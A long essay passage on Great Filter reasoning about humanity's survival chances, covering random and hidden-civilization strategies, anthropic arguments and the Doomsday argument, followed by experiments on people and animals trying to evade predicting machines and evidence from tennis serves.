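Miller and Felton also recommend looking for knowledge that earlier civilizations couldn't have had. Their example is dark energy, which astronomers believe is speeding up the expansion of the universe. If a civilization like ours couldn't have detected dark energy a billion years ago because the universe hadn't expanded enough, we should spend extra resources trying to use what we have learned about it to escape the filter.

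This helps with *f*, but only to a degree, because every civilization that reached our stage recently can make the same discovery. If these latecomers are one in a thousand civilizations, the bound allows them a chance of up to 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times better than the bound for a plan that one civilization in ten adopts. But a plan has to work as well as be new, and nobody has explained how dark energy would save anyone.

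Astronomers might also find out which plans went wrong. Miller and Felton want them to look for planets destroyed by physics experiments. If a plan's failure would be visible from far away and we see no such failures, that suggests few have tried the plan. Miller and Felton apply this reasoning to self-improving AI, which might expand through space and destroy everything in its path if it went badly wrong. We see no sign of this, and they think that should make us at least slightly more willing to try to build such an AI. For the same reason, Turchin and Yampolskiy say that a rogue AI can't be the late filter, and they credit the point to the researcher Katja Grace.

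The inference is shaky because an untried plan can still be a terrible one. This plan would also endanger the neighbours. According to the report of Miller's lecture, an AI much smarter than its makers could still cause its own destruction without foreseeing it. If such systems were usually destroyed before they spread, many civilizations could have built them without leaving anything for us to see.

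One kind of announcement could make a difference, though only to other civilizations. Building on a suggestion by Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the Great Filter, Turchin and Yampolskiy mention automatic radio transmitters that would start up only after a global catastrophe. A civilization that heard such a warning would know at least one thing to avoid. We have heard none, so we have to guess what extinct civilizations tried.

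### Leaving the path to chance

Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity, once it can coordinate globally, should use a quantum random generator to decide which technologies to develop and which to abandon. The generator could also determine how fast to develop, or whether to colonize space. The aim is to avoid the fate of civilizations that died out. If we are typical, any strategy that seems rational to us also seemed rational to them and led them to the same mistake. We don't know what that mistake was. It might have been a physics experiment, or giving up some technology needed for survival.

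They consider 100 civilizations that reached our level and died. If random strategies saved one in ten, ten should have survived, and we would expect to see them. They conclude that a random strategy makes sense only if it gives a survival chance of about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of dead civilizations. For 100 dead, they recommend about seven random choices between two options, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible results. At best, they say, this gives us a survival chance of about 1%.

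The ceiling of 1/*N* holds only if all *N* civilizations used a random strategy. If all 100 did, and each had a 10% chance of surviving, the probability that none survived is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so we could safely reject the 10% figure. If only five did, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so we could not reject it. If none did, we would learn nothing from their deaths about how well random strategies work. The ceiling is also not a strict limit, because it is based on the expected number of survivors. Even if all 100 used a random strategy, a 3% chance of survival would still leave no survivors about 5% of the time.

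We also can't infer the figure of seven choices from the number of dead civilizations, because how many choices we should randomize depends on what killed them. Suppose only one of seven technologies is fatal and giving up the others does no harm. If we toss a coin to decide whether to give up each one, we survive half the time. But if all seven tosses have to come out right, we survive only 1 time in 128. If the danger has nothing to do with these technologies, the tosses don't help.

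Randomizing doesn't exempt us from Shulman's bound either. A random draw makes our path hard to foresee, but other civilizations may also have thought of randomizing. If one civilization in a million survives, a random plan can give its adopters a 1 in 128 chance of surviving only if at most 128 civilizations in a million adopt it.

Turchin and Yampolskiy also noticed that if almost every civilization randomizes, most of them may die because they gave up the best available course, which would make randomizing itself the filter. They propose a "meta-random" strategy, in which a civilization first tosses a coin to decide whether to randomize at all. If the coin lands heads, it chooses a path at random. Otherwise, it follows whatever strategy looks best.

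Tossing a coin first to decide whether to make the random draw is itself a random plan, with different odds. Suppose the draw gives each of 128 paths an equal chance, including the ordinary course the civilization would have followed anyway. Adding the coin toss raises the probability of the ordinary course from 1/128 to 129/256, or just over 50%, and halves the probability of every other path to 1/256. If the ordinary course is fatal and exactly one other path is safe, the toss cuts the civilization's chance of survival from 1 in 128 to 1 in 256. If the ordinary course is safe, the toss is much better than the even draw but worse than not randomizing.

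Under the meta-random plan, a first coin toss decides whether a civilization tries to cheat the filter at all. According to the online post that preceded the paper, at least half won't try, so random behaviour can no longer explain why the sky is empty. That is true, and the toss can prevent the remedy from killing everybody. But it doesn't protect the half that carried on as usual. If the sky is empty anyway, something else must have killed them.

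Civilizations might not need to draw their strategies at random. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest using the age of the universe as a shared clock, which would assign different strategies to civilizations that arise at different times. This only works if earlier civilizations used the same schedule, and we can't check whether they did.

### Staying out of sight

Paul Almond suggested a different way out in a comment that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote. Humanity would adopt a binding policy of never becoming visible to any civilization with a similar policy. It could drop the policy only if persuasive evidence showed that a future filter was no longer a problem and would not be one even without the policy. We could keep developing technology as long as we hid its effects. If other civilizations at our stage reasoned the same way, the sky would look empty because they were all hiding, and we could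 survive without being exceptional.

The proposal depends on the fact that astronomers can only look for civilizations that spread visibly. If most survivors hide, *s* could be close to 1 and the sky would look just as empty. But the hiding would have to be almost universal, because a single civilization that didn't hide could fill the galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes this point about every explanation that relies on how civilizations behave. The paradox would be nearly as puzzling if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, or if 99% hid.

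Turchin and Yampolskiy call Almond's suggestion a correct application of decision theory. I would be more cautious. Choosing to hide may be good news about why the sky is empty, but it doesn't reduce the danger, just as the payment didn't in the case of the woman with the termite rumour. If some experiment destroys every civilization that performs it, hiding won't protect a civilization that performs it. The policy also gives up most of what surviving the filter was supposed to make possible. Turchin and Yampolskiy mention a grim variant in which the first civilization silently destroys all the others.

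### Which civilizations are like ours?

The forecast that we will fail rests on our resemblance to other civilizations, so it depends on which ones we count as similar. An agent's reference class is the group it considers itself a typical member of. Ours might be all civilizations with radio telescopes, only those that have worked out the idea of a late filter, or only those that have also agreed on a plan.

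Choosing a narrower reference class raises the upper limit on our chances of survival. If one civilization in a million survives and one in 1,000 understands the filter as well as we do, at most 1 in 1,000 of that group survives. If only one in 1,000 of those also acts on what it understands, the limit rises to 100%. The absence of visible civilizations then doesn't rule out a high survival rate in this narrower group, but it isn't evidence for one either. We would need an independent reason to think that the feature that defines the group also keeps its members alive.

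It also matters whether civilizations choose alike. Turchin and Yampolskiy hold that a late filter has to stop every civilization, whatever its biology or politics, and that the extinct ones all made the same mistake. If so, most paths may be untried, and a random one has some chance of working. But if alien species differ so much that their choices have little in common, then millions of civilizations have already tried millions of different paths, nearly all of them ended badly, and a random one probably would too. The random plan therefore needs civilizations to be similar enough to have made the same mistake, but not so similar that most of them also thought of randomizing.

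A late filter could consist of many independent crises rather than one mistake that civilizations share. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) considers a series of such crises, each of which a civilization survives about half the time. The chance of surviving 70 of them is below 1 in 10²¹. A plan that removed one crisis would double that chance but leave it negligible. A plan that removed 35 would raise it to about 1 in 34 billion. To survive a filter like this, we would need to be unusually good at dealing with nearly everything that could go wrong.

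Steady risk can have the same effect as a series of crises. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models self-replicating threats that a single person could possess, such as engineered microbes. With one choice of inputs, only one civilization in 10²⁴ is still communicating after 56,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.1% a year. But at that rate 37% of civilizations would survive their first thousand years, and some of them might use the time to settle other stars. The model can therefore explain an empty galaxy only if the risk stays high for tens of thousands of years in every civilization and none settles other stars during that time.

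### Reasoning from our own existence

Typicality can also affect how likely we think a late filter is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two assumptions about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were a random sample from all the actual past, present and future observers in its reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent treats its own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

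Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, uses an example from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or 1,000 on tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, you start with even odds on heads and tails. All the people created on heads are in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of those created on tails are, so learning your room number raises the chance of heads to 99%. Under self-indication, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then brings you back to even odds.

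In one possible universe, an early filter leaves a single civilization at our stage, and its descendants outnumber the people of our era by 1,000 to 1. In a second, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage and almost all of them die there. Self-indication favours the second universe by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people in our position. Self-sampling favours it by about the same factor if our reference class includes the descendants, because we would then be unusually early in the first universe but typical in the second. If the class includes only people at our stage, self-sampling gives no preference, because we would be typical in both.

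Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, developed the argument from self-indication. The absence of visible alien civilizations implies roughly how strong the whole filter must be, so if the part behind us is weaker, the part ahead must be stronger. A weaker past filter also lets more civilizations reach our stage, which makes it more probable under self-indication. Grace says, in a passage quoted by Xu, that we might start with only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lies ahead and still end up fairly confident in a large future filter.

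Suppose the whole filter lets through one star in 10²⁴. If half of it (in powers of ten) lies ahead of us, one star in 10¹² produces a civilization like ours. If only a factor of ten lies ahead, one star in 10²³ does. The first hypothesis predicts 10¹¹ times as many civilizations at our stage, which turns odds of a billion to one against it into odds of 100 to 1 in its favour.

Her later thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, compared three such principles, and she thought at most one could be correct. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three imply that human extinction is a greater risk than people otherwise think. Two imply this reliably, but self-sampling gives different results for some parameters.

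Many people distrust a principle that can overturn odds of a billion to one. Xu retells a story of Bostrom's in which physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them they needn't run the experiment that would decide between the two, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely.

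Self-indication favours any hypothesis that leaves room for more civilizations at our stage, so it also gives no special support to doom. Xu cites a calculation by Jay Olson and Toby Ord about someone who can't decide whether ambitious civilizations expand at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under self-indication, this person should become 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slow expansion leaves space for about 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours to have arisen by now. Slow or impossible travel would limit colonization without anyone having to die.

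*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on when a civilization arises, and we know roughly how old our galaxy is. This restricts the comparison to civilizations that arise at about the same time as ours. I don't think this removes the effect, since a weaker past filter would normally mean more of these civilizations too. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* opens with its author's objection to Grace and a note withdrawing it.

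Xu's objection, which came out of interviews with Shulman, is more damaging. A civilization that spread through space could run computer simulations of people in our situation. These simulated people could outnumber the people on all the planets of a universe with a late filter, and Xu supposes that they do so by a trillion to one. Self-indication then favours a universe with successful expansion and simulations by the same factor, so we should conclude that we are probably simulated. It has no strong implication about late filters in the unsimulated world. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd can reject self-indication, but Grace's argument depends on it. Xu and Shulman don't endorse self-indication either, so Shulman, who formulated future filter fatalism, doesn't rely on the best-known argument that the filter is late.

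### A world government that tries to outwit doomsday

Self-sampling also leads to an argument for an early end that doesn't depend on aliens. The Doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter and John Leslie compares a future in which 50 billion people ever live with one in which 5 trillion do. Suppose you initially give the short future a 1% chance. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin gives the updated probability as just over 50%, because being among the first 50 billion people is certain in the short future but has only a 1% chance in the long one. Under self-indication, the long future starts with a hundredfold advantage, which cancels this update.

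In 2001, Bostrom described a plan that uses this reasoning to the planner's advantage. A powerful future world government, UN++, learns that a natural disaster may be coming that would do great harm without ending humanity. In Turchin's account, it resolves to multiply the human population by ten if the disaster strikes. The disaster would then make people alive today unusually early among all humans, and under self-sampling, that is evidence against the disaster. If the disaster had a 50% chance before, the resolution appears to cut this to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

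The UN++ resolution can't affect a disaster whose causes are already under way. Turchin compares the case to Newcomb's problem, where an agent also does well by making the choice that would be good news about something already settled, but he sees no practical use for it. The cases differ in that Newcomb's predictor has examined the agent's choice, while nobody has done so in the UN++ case. The UN++ case seems a much better reason to doubt the version of self-sampling behind it than to believe that anyone could control the weather this way.

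If 1,000 governments on 1,000 planets passed the same resolution, and each faced a 50% chance of disaster, about 500 of them would be hit. An official who knew this and considered herself typical would put her own planet's chance of disaster at 50%, with or without the resolution. The trick seems to work only when we imagine a single civilization, with one history or the other. In a universe full of civilizations, which the late-filter hypothesis assumes, each planet has just as many early people whether or not disaster strikes it.

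The Doomsday argument holds in such a universe only as a claim about proportions. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* describes the Universal Doomsday Argument, which Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin published in 2006. A civilization that spreads between the stars can have so many people that almost every observer would belong to one, unless such civilizations are extremely rare. We don't belong to one, which suggests that they are rare. No single government could escape this version of the argument by promising more births, because its promise would hardly change the proportions.

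### Is the filter ahead, behind or absent?

All the bounds so far assume a late filter. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think our failure to detect aliens gives very little reason to believe in one. They criticize how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, so the product doesn't reflect how uncertain those guesses are.

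Sandberg and colleagues use invented numbers to show how uncertainty affects the chance of an empty galaxy. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization. Each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. With these best guesses, we would expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations per galaxy, but most of them are in a minority of crowded galaxies, while a few low factors are enough to leave many others empty.

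"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges that reflect current science to estimate the chance that we are alone. The range for how readily life begins is enormous, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Before accounting for the lack of visible aliens, these ranges give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from failed searches for radio signals, and the high ends from the absence of settlement in our part of the galaxy.

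Our failure to detect alien civilizations should most change the estimates we were least sure of. In the model in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", it lowers the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of how long a detectable civilization lasts by a factor of no more than about 2. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that the improbable step towards a detectable civilization is probably behind us, and that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

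That conclusion depends heavily on the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose for the later steps. They assume that at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable and that a detectable civilization lasts at least 100 years. Together, these two factors can vary by ten powers of ten, compared with about 200 powers of ten for the origin of life, so the model excludes a filter that stops all but one in 10²⁰ civilizations at our stage. They acknowledge that the result would change if the share of species that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten. Their ranges seem to me a reasonable starting point, since nobody has identified a mechanism that could destroy civilizations so reliably, but the model isn't independent evidence against one.

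Mills and colleagues question the other side of the comparison. In 1983, Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear is comparable to the Earth's whole habitable lifetime. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the lifetime of the Sun, so he inferred that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we are among the rare cases where it arrived in time. The improbable stages in this evolution are known as hard steps. The most common candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Each seems to have happened only once on Earth.

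Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for these single occurrences. The first lineage to succeed may have left no room for later ones. It may also have changed the planet so much that the step couldn't happen again, as when oxygen destroyed the atmosphere in which life began. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out and leaving no recognizable trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own light-harvesting bodies from bacteria only about 100 million years ago, more than 900 million years after the ancestors of plants did. It has three known species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would think this step had happened only once, in the ancestors of plants.

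On this view, humans took so long to appear because the Earth took so long to become habitable for them, and life elsewhere might follow a similar course. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted that model. They also say that the Great Filter depends on it, which I think goes too far. If the past steps are easy and no civilization has ever spread through the galaxy, the obstacle must lie ahead, so their theory would strengthen the fatalist's case.

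The lack of alien signals would not count against our own plans if the galaxy only seems empty. Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little of the available space. According to the report of Miller's lecture, we could not detect a twin of the Earth around even the nearest star. The report extends his comparison with a climber, who finds near the summit that many people crossed the mountain long ago and built villages on the far side, which he hadn't known how to look for. This explains why we have heard nothing better than it explains why nobody has come here, which was Fermi's question.

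Exploring other worlds could provide evidence about where the filter lies. Finding that life arose independently on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead of us. If explorers found only sterile worlds, the filter would be more likely to lie behind us.

### Planning without knowing

Until then we have to plan under uncertainty, and even moderate doubt about a late filter changes our overall prospects a great deal. Let *c* be the probability that there is a late filter, and suppose that a sensible plan gives us an 80% chance of survival if there isn't one and a 1 in 100,000 chance if there is:

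chance of survival = 0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.00001*c*

| Probability of a late filter | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

In every row, almost all of the plan's chance of success comes from the possibility that there is no late filter. Its success would surprise us only if we were already nearly certain that a late filter existed.

The same calculation shows when it is worth giving up a sensible plan for a strange one. Suppose that under a late filter a random plan gives us 1 chance in 128 and the sensible plan gives practically none, but that without a late filter the random plan lowers our chance from 80% to 40%. The random plan is better only if *c*/128 is greater than 0.4(1 − *c*), which requires *c* to be above 98%. If the strange plan gives us only 1 chance in 100,000 under a late filter and lowers our chance by just one percentage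 point otherwise, *c* has to be above 99.9%. Turchin and Yampolskiy say that randomizing makes sense only if we are sure that the other solutions to the Fermi paradox are false. They call it a last resort, a "plan D" for when all other plans have failed or are already well under way.

These thresholds assume that we care only about our own survival. Like the students who wanted somebody to pass, we might care instead that some civilization survives. If there is a late filter and a million civilizations are at our stage, 100,000 of them might reason as we do and adopt the same strange plan. If the plan raises each one's chance of survival from zero to 1 in 100,000, we can expect one survivor. If there is no late filter and we are alone, a different plan that improves our chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 expected survivors. With even odds on a late filter, the strange plan would then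 do 100 times as much good, even though each civilization that adopted it would almost certainly die.

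## Experiments with people and animals facing predicting machines

A researcher can set a person or an animal against a predicting machine hundreds of times and count how often the subject escapes prediction. Most of these experiments use some form of matching pennies. The subject chooses left or right, the machine forecasts the choice, and the subject wins if the forecast is wrong. By the minimax theorem, a subject who picks each side at random with equal probability will win 50% of rounds on average against any machine that can't observe the random draw. If a subject wins clearly less than that over a long run, the machine has detected a pattern in the subject's choices.

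### The Bell Labs machines

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built machines that played this game. Hagelbarger described his in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, published in *IRE Transactions on Electronic Computers* in March 1956. He built it from relays (electrically operated switches) and tested it against people and other machines. He thought a computer that could adjust to its surroundings might be useful to telephone companies, because their many customers' needs keep changing.

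Shannon described his own version in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that the player moves a lever left or right after the machine has secretly made its prediction. The machine scores a point if the prediction is right, and the player scores one if it is wrong. Because the player can't see the prediction, they can't simply do the opposite. The machine looks for certain types of pattern in the player's moves, records any it finds and predicts that they will continue.

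A machine can predict a player's choices with very little memory. It could record whether the player won each of the last two rounds and whether he switched sides between them, which gives eight possible situations. For each situation, it also records whether he then stayed on the same side or switched. If he has usually switched after losing twice on the same side, whether left or right, the machine predicts a switch the next time this happens. If it has no clear record for a situation, it can guess at random.

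Even a moderate habit is expensive against such a machine. Suppose a player switches sides after 70% of his losses, but is equally likely to stay or switch after a win. Once the machine has learned this, he wins half the rounds that follow a win and only 30% of those that follow a loss. If *w* is the share of rounds he wins,

*w* = 0.5*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

*w* = 0.375

He wins 37.5% of the time, although he chooses left and right equally often. A machine that only counted his lefts and rights could not exploit his choices.

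The machine needs many rounds to learn a weak habit. If a player chooses left 60% of the time, it takes about 100 rounds for the excess over an even split to reach twice the typical chance variation. The machine needs about 800 rounds to find a habit of that strength in each of eight equally common situations. This method would be of little use to Death, because he meets the man only once.

### Monkeys against three opponents

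Nobody can tell a monkey that a computer is predicting its choices, so the monkey has to adapt to the predictor through its rewards. Barraclough, Conroy and Lee (2004) had two rhesus monkeys play a version of matching pennies against a computer, according to *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions*. The monkeys chose the left or right target by moving their eyes. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* notes that the researchers were recording from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in making decisions.

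Lee and colleagues (2004) varied how much of the monkeys' behaviour the computer exploited. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* summarizes the results:

| What the computer did | How the monkeys chose |
|---|---|
| Chose each side half the time, whatever the monkey did | Favoured one target |
| Exploited any preference for one target | Chose the targets equally often, but tended to repeat a winning choice and abandon a losing one |
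| Also exploited links between successive choices | Weakened those links and became harder to predict |

The monkeys had no reason to randomize against the first opponent, because a monkey that always chose the left target would have won half the time, as often as one that tossed a coin. Against the second opponent, preferring one side made a monkey win less often, and the monkeys dropped the preference. They still tended to repeat a choice that won and switch after a loss. This didn't reduce their wins, because the computer didn't use that pattern to predict their choices. The habit weakened when the third opponent exploited it.

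The monkeys' behaviour therefore became more random as the predictor improved, but only in ways the predictor could exploit. They could do this without understanding that anything was predicting them. An animal that gives up a habit when it stops earning rewards will become harder to predict each time the machine learns to exploit something new. A 50% win rate against one predictor is also weak evidence of how the animal would do against a better one. A monkey with the same habit as the player who won 37.5% of his rounds could win about half its rounds against the second opponent, then start losing to a stronger one without changing its behaviour.

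In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice played a similar game against a computer. A mouse licked the left or right spout and received water only if the computer had chosen the same side. The computer forecast each lick from all the choices and rewards so far in the session, then chose the other side. The mice needed an average of about four weeks of daily training just to stop licking before the cue.

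### Outguessing the machine or ignoring it

Randomizing is a poor response to a predictor that the subject can beat. Tervo and colleagues (2014) set rats against computer competitors of different strengths. The first used the same program as the computer in the mouse experiment. Against the weaker competitors, the rats used the history of the game to anticipate the computer's choice. Against one they couldn't outguess, they switched to choosing largely without regard to how their earlier choices had turned out.

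*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* describes a competitive game between a fox and a rabbit, in which players tended to choose more randomly after a loss. The players who did this most were the least successful, against both simulated and real opponents. Choosing more randomly after a loss can still be a safe default, because it makes the player harder for a strong opponent to anticipate.

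Randomizing by default is more attractive the more likely the opponent is to be strong. Suppose that trying to outguess the opponent wins 60% of rounds against a weak one and 37.5% against a strong one, while randomizing wins 50% against either. Randomizing is then better only if the chance of facing the strong opponent is above 44%. Even weak opponents win some rounds, so a player who randomizes after every loss gives up his advantage over them.

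What people believe about their opponent also affects how randomly they play. In *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game*, Takahashi, Izuma and colleagues (2015) told subjects in a brain scanner that they were playing a person in some blocks of rounds and a computer in others, but the same computer program played every block. Both the supposed opponent and the subjects' winning rate affected how random their choices were. The researchers manipulated the winning rate, so it isn't a measure of how well the subjects avoided prediction.

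Takahashi and colleagues measured randomness by entropy. For a player who chooses left with probability *p*, the entropy of a single choice is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 1 bit when the two sides are equally likely and 0 when the player always chooses the same one. A player who chooses left 60% of the time still has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a player can score close to the maximum and still have a bias that lets a machine win 60% of rounds. Someone who strictly alternates between left and right scores a full bit if the entropy is calculated from single choices, even though his next move is certain. A calculation based on longer sequences would detect the alternation.

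For this reason it helps to measure particular habits as well. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* measured them in a game where people touched one of two shapes on a screen and a computer tried to predict which. The computer used four types of algorithm, including one that looked for patterns in the choices and another that did so in the switches between them. Besides entropy, the researchers tracked how often people repeated a winning choice and how often they switched after a loss. The computer could exploit both habits, so players had to suppress them to get close to the 50% win rate of unpredictable play.

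### A duel over when to move

The penny-matching machines predict the subject's next move only from his past behavior. A group in Berlin gave its machine more revealing data, the electrical activity of the subject's brain just before he acts.

A slow electrical change called the readiness potential can begin over the motor areas of the brain more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, used it in a contest between ten people and a computer. Each person chose when to press a floor button with one foot. They won a point if they pressed it while a light on the screen was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red.

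The experiment had three stages. In the first, the light turned red at random times while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The researchers used these recordings to train a program to recognize an approaching movement. In the second and third stages, the program monitored the person's brain activity and tried to turn the light red before the press. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same laboratory, gives the approximate results, with the last row here worked out from the others:

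| How the trial ended | Random red lights (stage 1) | Red lights from the program (stages 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed on green and won a point | 67% | 33% |
| The person pressed on red and lost a point | Very rare | 20% |
| The person began to move but stopped | Very rare | 15% |
| The light turned red and the person showed no movement | About a third | About a third |

The program halved the rate at which people won points. The researchers told participants about the predictor only after the second stage and asked them to move unpredictably, but this didn't help. The participants' readiness potentials didn't differ significantly across the three stages, and the program kept triggering red lights in the third. With only ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. Practice or tiredness might also have hidden an improvement, because everyone learned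 about the predictor at the same point.

An earlier conference poster by Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2014), *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel*, reported a similar contest. Ten people tried to press a button without being predicted, and the program caught 52% of their movements, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The program had to pick out a moment in time rather than choose between two options, so 50% is not the chance level. Without information from the brain, it could have caught half the movements only by turning the light red very often, which would have raised many false alarms. The poster and the later paper may share some data, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

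A person may fail to be unpredictable here even if the moment of movement is random. On one theory of the readiness potential, random fluctuations in the brain add up until they reach a threshold, and then the person moves. If so, electrodes can detect the build-up before it reaches the threshold. A person who can press at any moment then gains little from having so many moments to choose from, just as leaks limit what a man gains from having many refuges.

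But the program predicted much less far ahead than Death, and often only detected a movement that had already begun. In most of the trials where people lost a point, the light turned red after electrical activity in the calf showed that the movement was under way, but before the foot reached the button.

### Early warnings and silent predictions

People could defy a prediction revealed by a red light if the light came early enough. They rarely moved at all if it appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it appeared later, they couldn't stop themselves from starting to move, but they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* calls this limit the point of no return and notes that it probably varies between trials.

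The researchers hid the prediction from the person in 40% of the trials in the second and third stages. When the program detected an approaching movement in these trials, it recorded the time but left the light green until the person pressed the button. Many of these hidden predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. The program could therefore predict a movement early and be right if the prediction stayed hidden, but a red light shown equally early gave the person time to prove the prediction wrong.

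The trials that ended without any visible movement are harder to interpret, because the person might have cancelled a movement or the program might have raised a false alarm. The researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that comes from a different source than the readiness potential. They found it in these trials but not in those where the light had turned red at random, so at least some people had probably been getting ready to move and then stopped.

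People who stopped in time defied the forecast and avoided losing a point, but they didn't win one. To win a point, they had to press the button before the program reacted.

### Trying to suppress the signal

People might be harder to predict if they could see the size of the brain signal used to predict their movements. Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021), in *Suppress Me if You Can*, tested this with 22 people and kept 19 in the analysis. Each person pressed a pedal 100 times while the researchers trained a program to measure this signal, called the readiness potential. After each of the next 300 presses, the person saw a number showing how large the signal had been. An average signal scored 50, and a signal one standard deviation smaller scored 35. The researchers asked people to find a mental strategy to make the number as low as possible.

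The scores didn't fall over the 300 presses. The data were about 4.5 times as likely if practice had no effect as if it lowered the scores, which is moderate evidence that people weren't learning to suppress the signal. They were also poor judges of how predictable they were. Fourteen of the 19 said it was hard or very hard to find a strategy that worked, yet the most common rating of their influence over the scores was the middle of the scale. They may have remembered the times when a strategy happened to coincide with a low score.

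About one movement in five had a signal less than half the average size. In the earlier contest, the program turned the light red only when the signal passed a threshold, so these movements would have had a better chance of escaping detection. They occurred at a fairly steady rate throughout the experiment, and people apparently couldn't produce them at will. Someone who kept playing against such a detector would sometimes escape, but couldn't count on escaping on any particular attempt.

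Longer training might change this. Paralysed patients have learned over weeks or months to control related slow brain signals, but these participants had only 300 presses. The researchers also paid them €10 an hour, so they had much less reason to persist than someone whose life depended on succeeding.

The instructions ruled out another possible means of escape, because people had to wait for a spontaneous urge to move and avoid planning the movement in advance. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues cite other experiments in which the readiness potential was almost absent before deliberate decisions about what an option was worth. If people were free to choose on those grounds, this detector might have little signal to pick up, though a machine trained on other brain signals could still detect the decision.

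## Field evidence from sport, predators and published trading rules

Professional athletes have a much stronger reason to get good at being unpredictable than someone paid €10 an hour to press a pedal, and they have devoted much of their lives to their sport. Researchers can also compare records of their matches with the best odds from game theory.

### Tennis serves

On a first serve, a tennis player nearly always aims at the far left or the far right of the service box, and the receiver leans towards one side before knowing which. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), illustrate the contest with invented figures for the server's chance of winning the point:

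| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Server aims left | 58% | 79% |
| Server aims right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points whether aiming left or right. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points when aiming left and 61% when aiming right, and should aim left more often. A receiver who leans left and right in the best proportions makes the two win rates equal, so Walker and Wooders tested whether servers won equally often on both sides.

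Comparing the server's win rates on the two sides tests the receiver, who is the predictor here. Even a server who chose sides with the wrong odds would win equally often on both against a receiver who leaned left two times in three. Walker and Wooders couldn't check the server's odds directly, because they had no record of which way the receiver leaned.

Their second test checks whether the direction of each serve is independent of the ones before it. Even a server who mixes left and right in the best proportions is predictable if his serves follow a pattern. Walker and Wooders counted runs, or unbroken strings of serves in the same direction. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. At the 1984 French Open, John McEnroe hit 42 first serves to the left and 30 to the right from one side of the court, in 45 runs. The same serves in random order would average 36 runs, so he was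 switching direction too often.

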